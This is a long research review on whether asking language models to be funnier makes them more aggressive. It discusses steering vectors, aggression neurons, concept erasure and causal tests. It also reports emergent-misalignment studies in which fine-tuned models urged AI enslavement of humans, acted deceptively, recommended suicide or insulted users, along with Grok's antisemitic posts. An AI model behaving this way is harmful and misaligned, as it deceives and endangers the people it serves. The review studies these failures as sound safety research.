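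Their test suite, SteerScope, takes 500 concepts and has GPT-4o-mini score from 0 to 2 how clearly a reply expresses the target concept. It measures side effects with eleven scores for fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and similar qualities. Each score's loss is a fraction of its possible range, and the overall side effect is the plain average:

side effect = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*₁₁) / 11

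Some activation methods made the model express the concept more strongly than the better prompting method did, but all of those had a larger average side effect. On the larger model, a trained method called A-PSR, which adjusts the change to the activations for each token, raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with an average side effect of 12% of the range. The table shows part of the trade-off for the smaller model on English prompts, with every score out of 2.

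| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The difference-of-means vector, the usual tool for measuring overlap, did worst of the three. Its side effects may be due more to the crudeness of the tool than to how the model stores concepts.

Yang and colleagues checked whether their conclusion depended on weighting the eleven scores equally. Prompting remained unbeaten in over 99.8% of a million random sets of weights. When most of the weight fell on only a few scores, the share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. These uneven weights are closer to the customer's priorities, since she cares about whether the email insults Mr Harlow and not about the model's mathematics. However, none of the eleven scores measures insults.

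The SteeringSafety benchmark is more relevant here because it measures entanglement in the text a model produces, across what Yang and colleagues describe as nine safety-related areas. A model could score badly even if all its directions were perpendicular, because later layers might mix them or the steering might simply damage the replies.

Steering works about as well as prompting for some kinds of behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, presumably because a single vector can't supply facts about someone's life. Humour is probably more like a personality trait than an imitation of a public figure.

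But the steered replies often failed to address the question. Their average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. As the steering grew stronger, the expression of a trait rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. If a vector makes a text both funnier and less coherent, a judge may well rate it as ruder too. Anyone who measures aggression under steering should therefore use the weakest steering that makes the text funny.

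### Reversing the push

A side effect of steering can come from the concept in the vector or from general damage to the model, and reversing the vector helps to show which. Yang and colleagues noticed that weak steering sometimes improved a model's other scores. They reversed the vectors on the smaller model and measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Some of the gains disappeared or turned into losses, which the researchers took as a sign that the concepts were entangled with the ability being tested.

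The reasoning is easier to follow with a formula. For small pushes, write the change in some score as

*E*(α) = *b*α + *c*α²

Steering both towards and away from humour helps separate its link to aggression from damage caused by the steering itself. Suppose that steering towards humour raises aggression by 0.5 points and steering equally far away from humour raises it by 0.1. Half the difference, 0.2, is the part that changes sign when the steering is reversed. Half the sum, 0.3, appears in both directions and looks like damage. Someone who steered only towards humour would have attributed all 0.5 points to the link between the two concepts.

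The slopes in the cross-effect matrix already have this protection, because the five strengths lie symmetrically around zero and the *c*α² term cancels out. An effect that appears equally in both directions therefore doesn't count as a side effect in that experiment, however large it is.

However, reversal by itself is a weak test of entanglement, because almost any vector, including a random one, will help a little in one direction and hurt a little in the other. A value of *b* well outside the range that random vectors produce would support a link between humour and aggression. The published reversal test is also limited to MMLU, which has little to do with tone.

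### Aggression neurons

Researchers can also intervene on single neurons, the individual units inside a layer, instead of pushing along a direction. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, looked for neurons connected with aggression in four small chatbots. They recorded how often each neuron was active on a large collection of aggressive texts and on an equally large collection of friendly ones. If *p* is the aggressive texts' share of the two rates, the neuron's score is the entropy

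−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

A neuron equally active on both kinds of text has *p* = 0.5 and the highest possible score, 0.69. One active on 9% of aggressive tokens and 1% of friendly ones has *p* = 0.9 and a score of 0.33. The researchers chose the lowest-scoring 1 to 10% of neurons and either set their activations to zero or fixed them at their usual level on aggressive text. Then they asked the models 75 questions designed to provoke aggression. The table gives the share of aggressive answers before any change and after the change that had the largest effect.

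| Model | Before | Highest after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1% | 5% |

The result for Qwen is hard to dismiss, because changes to its middle layers produced 21% aggressive answers on average. The results for the other models are weaker. Each figure on the right is the highest from a search over two methods, several numbers of neurons and four groups of layers, and Phi's rise amounts to about three answers out of 75. In Llama, changing neurons throughout the model gave an average of 7%, slightly less than with no change. Changing more neurons didn't reliably increase the share of aggressive answers, which in most of the models peaked at an intermediate number of neurons and then fell or levelled off.

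Oddly, silencing the neurons also made the models more aggressive, and the 36% for Qwen came from silencing. This may be because the entropy score doesn't distinguish neurons more active on aggressive tokens from those more active on friendly ones. A neuron active on 1% of aggressive tokens and 9% of friendly ones scores 0.33, the same as a neuron with those percentages reversed. If the selected set included both kinds, setting them all to zero would have removed some of what keeps a model friendly. The questions also called for aggressive answers, so a rise may reflect weaker restraint more than greater hostility.

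The study shows that changing a small part of a model can cause aggressive text, which no probe could establish. The main experiments score only aggression, so the study provides no evidence about jokes. The obvious next step is to change the same neurons while the model writes something funny and have people rate the jokes.

### Narrower pushes and perpendicular ones

If side effects come from pushing too much of the model at once, a smaller intervention might avoid them. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for such an intervention in attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. They studied six personas in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, among them a humorous one and an evil one. To find out where a persona arises, they measured how much each head in a layer contributed to the persona's vector:

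*s* = (head's contribution) · (whole attention layer's vector)

In each model, three heads in a single layer contributed strongly to all six personas. Izawa and colleagues report that steering only those heads controls the persona with much less loss of coherence than the usual method of changing the whole activation.

Choosing which heads to change improves coherence, but a coherent email can still be insulting. The same heads contribute to both the humorous and the evil persona, so selecting those heads doesn't separate the two. The personas don't necessarily overlap, because one head can write along many different directions. A researcher would have to separate them by direction within the heads.

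Standard tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's writing. In the study, scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, stayed within about half a percentage point of normal for every persona except the one that makes things up, even when the steered text had already become incoherent.

The other common remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular. As mentioned earlier, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found that this didn't stop personality vectors from interfering with each other. The two-dimensional model from before shows how that can happen. Subtracting the aggression component from the humour vector leaves

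*v* − 0.6*a* = (0.64, −0.48)

which has no component along *a*. But suppose that the next few layers double the first coordinate. The push arrives as (1.28, −0.48), and its aggression reading is 0.38. Without the subtraction, the reading would have been 1.2. Making the vectors perpendicular removed about two thirds of the side effect and left the rest, because the angle was right only at the layer where the researcher measured it.

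This weakens the test proposed at the start for the causal claim, which was to remove the overlap from the humour vector and then steer with it. If the mockery continues, the overlap may have returned a few layers later. There was already little reason to expect a single corrected vector to be enough, because steering for expertise, one of the repairs tried on concise replies, failed in a similar way to the prompts it was meant to improve on.

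### The missing causal test

All these experiments change the model's activations artificially, but the customer only typed a request. To explain her email, a researcher should start with the same request and measure how much of the extra aggression passes through the model's aggression component. Causal mediation analysis is well suited to this problem. Statisticians developed it for questions such as how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure.

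The researcher would take a few hundred drafts like Dana Reyes's and give each to an open model with two requests, one to rewrite it and one to make it funnier. For each draft, the average reading along the aggression direction *a* during the plain rewrites gives a neutral level, *m*. The model then writes the funny version again, but at every token the researcher resets the reading to that level:

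*h*′ = *h* + (*m* − *h · a*)*a*

Since *a* has length 1, the new reading *h*′ · *a* equals *m*, and everything at right angles to *a* stays the same. The reset has to be applied at many layers, or later layers may rebuild what it removed. Finally, readers who don't know which version is which score all the emails for both humour and aggression.

The numbers below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 4.

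| Condition | Aggression | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Funnier | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Funnier, aggression component held at neutral | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Funnier, random push of the same size | 1.8 | 3.0 |

In this imaginary model, the request for humour raises aggression by 0.6 points, but by only 0.1 when the component stays at its neutral level. So 0.5 points of the increase pass through that component, and the other 0.1 reaches the text some other way. The emails remain almost as funny, so the customer could have received a funny email without the insults.

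The last row controls for the possibility that any interference makes a model write more blandly. Holding the activations steady along a random direction would change them too little, because their component along that direction barely differs between the two requests. Instead, the random vector added at each token should be as long as the correction it replaces. A stricter control would hold steady some other quality that rises with the request, such as informality. If that reduced aggression just as much, the aggression component would have no special role.

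A result like this would show that the aggression component carries the effect, but not why it rose in the first place. Overlap could have raised it automatically as the model moved towards humour. Or the model could have taken "funnier" as an invitation to ridicule and moved towards aggression separately. The readings themselves give some help here. Suppose that the request moves the activation by *p* units along the humour direction and *q* along the aggression direction, and that their cosine is *c*. Then

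rise in humour reading = *p* + *cq*

rise in aggression reading = *cp* + *q*

If *c* is 0.3 and the humour and aggression readings rise by 5 and 4 units, the equations give *p* ≈ 4.2 and *q* ≈ 2.7. Overlap accounts for only about 1.3 of the 4 units of aggression, and the rest comes from a separate movement along the aggression vector. If the aggression reading had risen by 1.5 units instead, *q* would be zero and overlap would explain the whole rise. The calculation applies to one layer and needs vectors from balanced examples, because unbalanced examples would themselves make the vectors overlap.

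A negative result would also need careful interpretation. If aggression stayed at 1.8 with the component held, the model might be using some other direction to produce insults. The cross-effect experiments make this plausible, because probes trained on ordinary text tracked the effects of steering poorly. The researcher should first confirm that pushing along *a* in a plain rewrite makes the text more aggressive.

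### If the jokes disappear too

Suppose instead that holding the aggression component steady lowers humour from 3.0 to 1.6, almost to the level of a plain rewrite. The model might be unable to be funny without being aggressive, but humour would also fall if *a* contained some humour, for instance because jokes were more common among the aggressive examples. Holding the component steady would then cancel part of the requested increase in humour. Humour could also fall because the correction damaged the text, which the random push and a fluency score should reveal.

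If ridicule disappears but puns and self-mockery survive, the model has lost only the humour that needed a victim, which an average score would hide. If puns disappear too, *a* probably contains something that all jokes share. The strongest evidence of true entanglement would be that changing the activations with a vector from balanced examples left the model fluent but stopped it joking altogether, even when the prompt asked for a joke about the customer herself.

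LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, offers a more thorough version of the intervention. It removes all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could use, while changing the activations as little as possible on average. If *d* is the difference between the average activations on aggressive and other texts, Σ is the covariance matrix and μ is the overall average, it computes

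*x*′ = *x* − *d* · [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ)] / [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*]

Afterwards, the two kinds of text have the same average activation, so no linear classifier can do better on them than always giving the same answer. Subtracting the component along a probe's direction doesn't guarantee this, because another probe can often still tell the two kinds of text apart.

Erasure, however, shows whether the model needs to represent aggression in order to be funny, which is a slightly different question. A model might need to do so even for a kind joke, to avoid insulting anyone, and erasing the concept could then make its jokes ruder. Holding the component at the level of a plain rewrite removes only the rise and keeps that information. LEACE also leaves behind anything that only a non-linear classifier could detect, and the model's later layers could still use it because they aren't linear.

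Every intervention needs two scores, one for changing what it should and one for leaving the rest unchanged. RAVEL, a benchmark for separating the facts that a model stores about the same thing, uses both. For example, a researcher might copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds a city's country from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan, but its answers about other properties of Paris, such as its language, should stay the same. RAVEL averages the two scores, so an intervention that changes everything can't do well.

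The invented results for the desk emails can be scored in much the same way. Holding the aggression component removed 0.5 of the 0.6-point rise in aggression, or 83%, and kept 1.5 of the 1.6-point rise in humour, or 94%. If the jokes had disappeared as well, the first score would be the same and the second would fall to 13%. Both scores depend on how well people can rate a joke, which is harder than checking which country a model puts Paris in.

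## Evidence from fine-tuning and from deployed chatbots

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, allows a test that steering doesn't. A researcher can train a model on replies that are funny but never hostile, then count the insults in its replies to ordinary requests. If insults become more common, training for humour has also made the model more hostile, so the two qualities probably share something inside the model.

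What they share needn't be a direction in the activations. Let *L*(jokes) be the model's error on the training jokes and *L*(insults) its error on a set of insults that it never trains on. One small training step of size η changes the second error by about

change in *L*(insults) ≈ −η ∇*L*(jokes) · ∇*L*(insults)

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, the model becomes more likely to write the insults. Each gradient has an entry for every parameter in the model, so the dot product measures the overlap between two sets of parameter changes. The overlap could come from humour itself or from anything else that jokes and insults share, such as slang or the fact that a polite chatbot seldom writes either.

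### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) describes models trained to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, these models said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, so the code alone can't explain it.

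Another possible explanation is that such training removes restraints. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a forum post, argues that the fine-tuned GPT-4o was reverting towards the text predictor it had been before OpenAI made it a chatbot. If so, a model that became rude after training on jokes might only have lost some of its politeness.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives evidence against the simplest version of this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then did the same with a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Both versions became highly misaligned, although the second had fewer inhibitions to lose.

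The second version also had a fault like the one in the desk email. OpenAI had trained it to answer forbidden requests, including requests for cruel insults. Even before the training on bad advice, 7% of its answers to the test questions counted as misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems, and most of the rest were reckless instructions or lists of insults nobody had requested. Training a model to insult people on request may therefore make it do so unprompted, though this model had also learned to answer many other kinds of harmful request.

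### Sarcasm features in GPT-4o

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million components. They ran 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 components whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each. Of the ten that affected misalignment most, they relate six to sarcasm, some more loosely than others. The table shows the top four.

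| Component | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Speech by morally questionable characters |
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire | Reports of people speaking sarcastically |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |

Strengthening these components made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The toxic persona had the largest effect. The result for the original model is especially useful because it shows that the components were linked to misalignment before fine-tuning, which can alter the representations it is meant to reveal.

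This is the best evidence so far that pushing a model towards one kind of humour can bring out malice. But misalignment here means an intention to harm or control people, or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. A suggestion to rob a bank fits that definition, but the jibe about Mr Harlow's counting probably doesn't. The grader also treated satirical and absurd answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples, so the misalignment score leaves out many attempts at humour.

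Written sarcasm also looks like bad advice. A satirist who recommends a brisk swim for pneumonia writes much the same words as a model that gives dangerous medical advice. So training on bad advice could make the sarcasm components more active even if they had nothing to do with hostility. Some results fit this explanation. Obviously wrong advice activated the component for sarcasm in fiction more than subtly wrong advice did, and led to more satirical answers. Strengthening the sarcasm and satire component could make answers factually wrong, while strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors. The link between sarcasm and misalignment may therefore partly depend on falsehood, which would also explain why a joking component helped detect untrue answers in Gemma.

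Wang and colleagues also measured the cosines between the ten components. This is close to the missing comparison of humour with aggression, although it covers only sarcasm and a toxic persona. The components overlapped more than random ones, but the largest overlaps were among four sarcasm components rather than between sarcasm and the toxic persona.

None of the ten labels refers to puns or self-mockery. In people, sarcasm is associated with the aggressive style of humour, so a link between sarcasm and malice is unsurprising and is weak evidence about gentler jokes.

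### The same search in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained copies of each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and trained other copies on good answers in the same field. In testing, 17 to 35% of responses from the models trained on harmful answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% (one in 240) from those trained on good answers.

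In all four models, components for sarcasm were more active after the harmful training than after the good training, and components for empathetic language and refusals were less active. But most of the components that changed had no obvious connection with misalignment. The researchers picked about 30 from each model to test, mainly by reading their labels, and gave priority to sarcastic or mocking ones, so the number of sarcasm components they tested partly reflects what they were looking for.

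Of the 126 components they tested, 25 made a well-behaved model misaligned. Some of these concerned sarcasm, but the strongest in each model had a different label:

| Model | Strongest component | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

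Steering with components picked at random from those that had changed most produced almost no misalignment, so steering in general wasn't responsible. But the size of a component's change during training did not predict how much misalignment it could cause. Greater activity in a sarcasm component is therefore weak evidence that sarcasm causes a model's bad behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues also traced the components to human writing by finding the web pages that activated them most. The pages for sarcasm components covered many subjects but shared a tone of irony, mockery and cynical criticism. This fits the idea that models learn to associate humour with contempt from human text, though the researchers couldn't check whether the models had trained on these pages.

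When they fine-tuned three of the models on tidied versions of pages that activated other components, misalignment never rose above 4.6%, and at that level almost a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages produced up to 10.8% misalignment, with only 5% of answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written training data produced misaligned answers mainly when it also produced incoherent ones.

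In an experiment on humour, a model fine-tuned on raw jokes from Reddit might stay polite because the jokes don't look like a chatbot's replies, or become rude because its writing has become incoherent. The training jokes should therefore be part of coherent replies to users.

### Training on swearing

The closest published experiment trained a model on swearing rather than jokes. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a forum post, describes the experiment, which started with Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions about Wikipedia topics. Another model added swear words while keeping the facts. Two models then rejected any answer that had become hostile to the reader or derogatory about other people, leaving about 2,000. The experimenter trained one copy of Llama on these and another on the original answers.

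The copy trained on swearing sometimes insulted users. When one said they were bored, it asked what they were bored with and told them, in coarse terms, not to be a coward. If the filters worked, the model had not learned this hostility directly from the examples. According to the post, it was hostile because it had taken on the persona of someone who swears a lot. Such people are presumably ruder than average in the text that models learn from.

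The LLM judge made the problem look much worse than it was. It gave a foul-mouthed but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100 for alignment. Telling the judge to ignore profanity reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The experimenter then read the 75 lowest-scoring answers and considered only 10 clearly malicious, compared with none from the copy trained on clean answers. This shows how easily a detector can mistake vulgarity for malice, as the faulty-measurement explanation predicts. The 75 answers weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model was malicious.

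Other odd styles can have similar effects. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a GPT model trained on harmless answers with a toilet theme occasionally produced harmful ones. Similar training without the toilet theme had less effect. But the model also initially gave the toilet-themed answers much lower probability, with a loss of about 6 nats per token compared with 3 for the other answers (typical token probabilities of about 0.25% and 5%). Perhaps any training that pushes a chatbot far from its usual manner weakens its good behaviour a little. If so, a rise in aggression after training on jokes would not be specific to humour.

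Even ordinary training data can make a model's answers more toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes fine-tuning a Mistral model on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers. When the model complied with harmful requests, an automatic detector rated its answers as more toxic on average than before fine-tuning.

### Models trained to be funny

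Models trained to be funny already exist. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to adopt each of 11 personas, including a humorous one and a sarcastic one. For each persona, they wrote a list of about ten first-person statements. They had a larger model write replies that followed the list, and trained the small model to prefer these to its own replies. They then trained the small model on its own descriptions of its new character and on conversations with itself.

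To see how a persona had changed a model, the researchers asked the model to choose one of two traits and reply in that manner, and an LLM judge guessed which it had chosen. The pairs came from a list of 144 traits that includes "humorous", "arrogant", "argumentative" and "respectful", but not "hostile". The detailed discussion covers three personas other than the humorous one, so it doesn't show whether funny models became more aggressive.

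The humorous persona is a poor test because its instructions allow teasing only if it "remains respectful". The sarcastic persona is less restrained. When a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the sarcastic Llama congratulated them on "another brilliant observation from the depths of internet research". The reply mocks the user, but it is hard for a sarcastic character to disagree with someone without mocking them.

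A better experiment would train copies of one model on different versions of the same replies, then have all of them write plain complaints like Dana Reyes's:

| Version of the replies | What an increase in insults would suggest |
|---|---|
| Plain | Fine-tuning in general weakens politeness |
| Pirate speech | Unusual styles weaken politeness |
| Kind jokes | Humour brings aggression, if the increase is larger than for pirate speech |

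The test requests don't ask for anything funny, so the model couldn't be interpreting "funnier" as an invitation to ridicule. An increase in aggression specific to training on kind jokes would therefore be evidence against the idea that an ambiguous request alone causes the aggression. The increase could come from overlap between the humour and aggression directions, or from the model adopting the persona of a joker, including a joker's other habits. To help distinguish these two explanations, researchers could measure the cosine similarity between the directions before training and check whether aggression increased more in models with a higher similarity.

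The experiment would need more answers than studies of emergent misalignment often use. Vetter and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of eight questions, or 240 per model. If insults appeared in 3% of answers after training on kind jokes and 1% after training on plain replies, the difference would be about 1.6 standard errors with 240 answers per model and about 3.2 with 1,000.

The training replies should also cover the same kinds of task as the test. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the damage attributed to a warm tone comes from a mismatch between the training data and the tests. Training on jokes in casual conversation could cause the same problem if the test used complaints.

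### Whether safer training makes models less funny

If humour and aggression are entangled, training a model to be less offensive should make it less funny. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024) examined how useful language models were to comedians, and its topics included censorship and offensive speech. Comedians' opinions can show whether a chatbot is useful for writing comedy, but only comparing the same model before and after safety training can show how that training affected its jokes.

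*CleanComedy* (2024) filtered toxic jokes out of a collection and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Human raters found the fine-tuned models less funny than the ordinary chat version of Llama. For Russian, the paper suggests that annotators found the cleaner jokes more boring.

Removing toxic jokes may not have caused the low scores. The fine-tuned models differed from the chat version in all their additional training, and the researchers mention limited data as a possible reason. The chat version also had a more forceful prompt, which told it that its income and career depended on how funny it was. A fair comparison would require training two copies of Llama on equally large sets of jokes, one filtered and one unfiltered. In English, the filtered human jokes scored almost as high as those of GPT-4o, the best of the models, so clean jokes can be funny.

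*HumorReject* (2025) describes a safety method that trains a model to answer harmful requests with jokes instead of a standard refusal. GPT-4o wrote the jokes, with instructions to avoid a negative tone, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked that they were harmless. A model trained this way should learn to associate humour with harmlessness, at least when responding to harmful requests.

There is some evidence that the choice of training examples can change the overlap between concepts in a model, as well as the model's behaviour. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training models to be warm made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. They then rewrote the users' messages in the training data to sound disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. Models trained on this data stayed warm but produced less harmful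 text than models given ordinary warmth training. In probes, the directions for warmth and compliance also appeared to have moved further apart, though Cheung and Yang call this evidence only suggestive.

The equivalent experiment for humour would train a model on angry messages answered with kind jokes. If insults became rarer and the humour and aggression directions became less similar, the causal claim would be more plausible. This still wouldn't prove it, because the training could cause both changes independently.

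### Grok's antisemitic posts

Deployed chatbots provide evidence from outside the laboratory, but the causes of their behaviour are usually harder to identify. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that, shortly before this, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

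xAI's explanation was that an update had accidentally added some old instructions to Grok's prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible and blamed three, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

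None of the three lines is an instruction to joke. Even if other lines in the prompt were, the case couldn't isolate the effect of humour, because Grok was also allowed to offend people and told to copy the tone of posts that were sometimes extremist. Either could produce hostile replies on its own.

The incident is also weak evidence about the effects of training. xAI described the update as "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. If so, a change of prompt caused the incident, although the model's earlier training may have affected how it responded.

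A developer could separate the effects of humour from those of permission to offend by sending the same posts to a chatbot with four prompts: one that asks for humour, one that permits offence, one that does both and one that does neither. A sarcastic or comic setting that users can turn on and off would allow a similar comparison, as long as it didn't also tell the chatbot to be rude.
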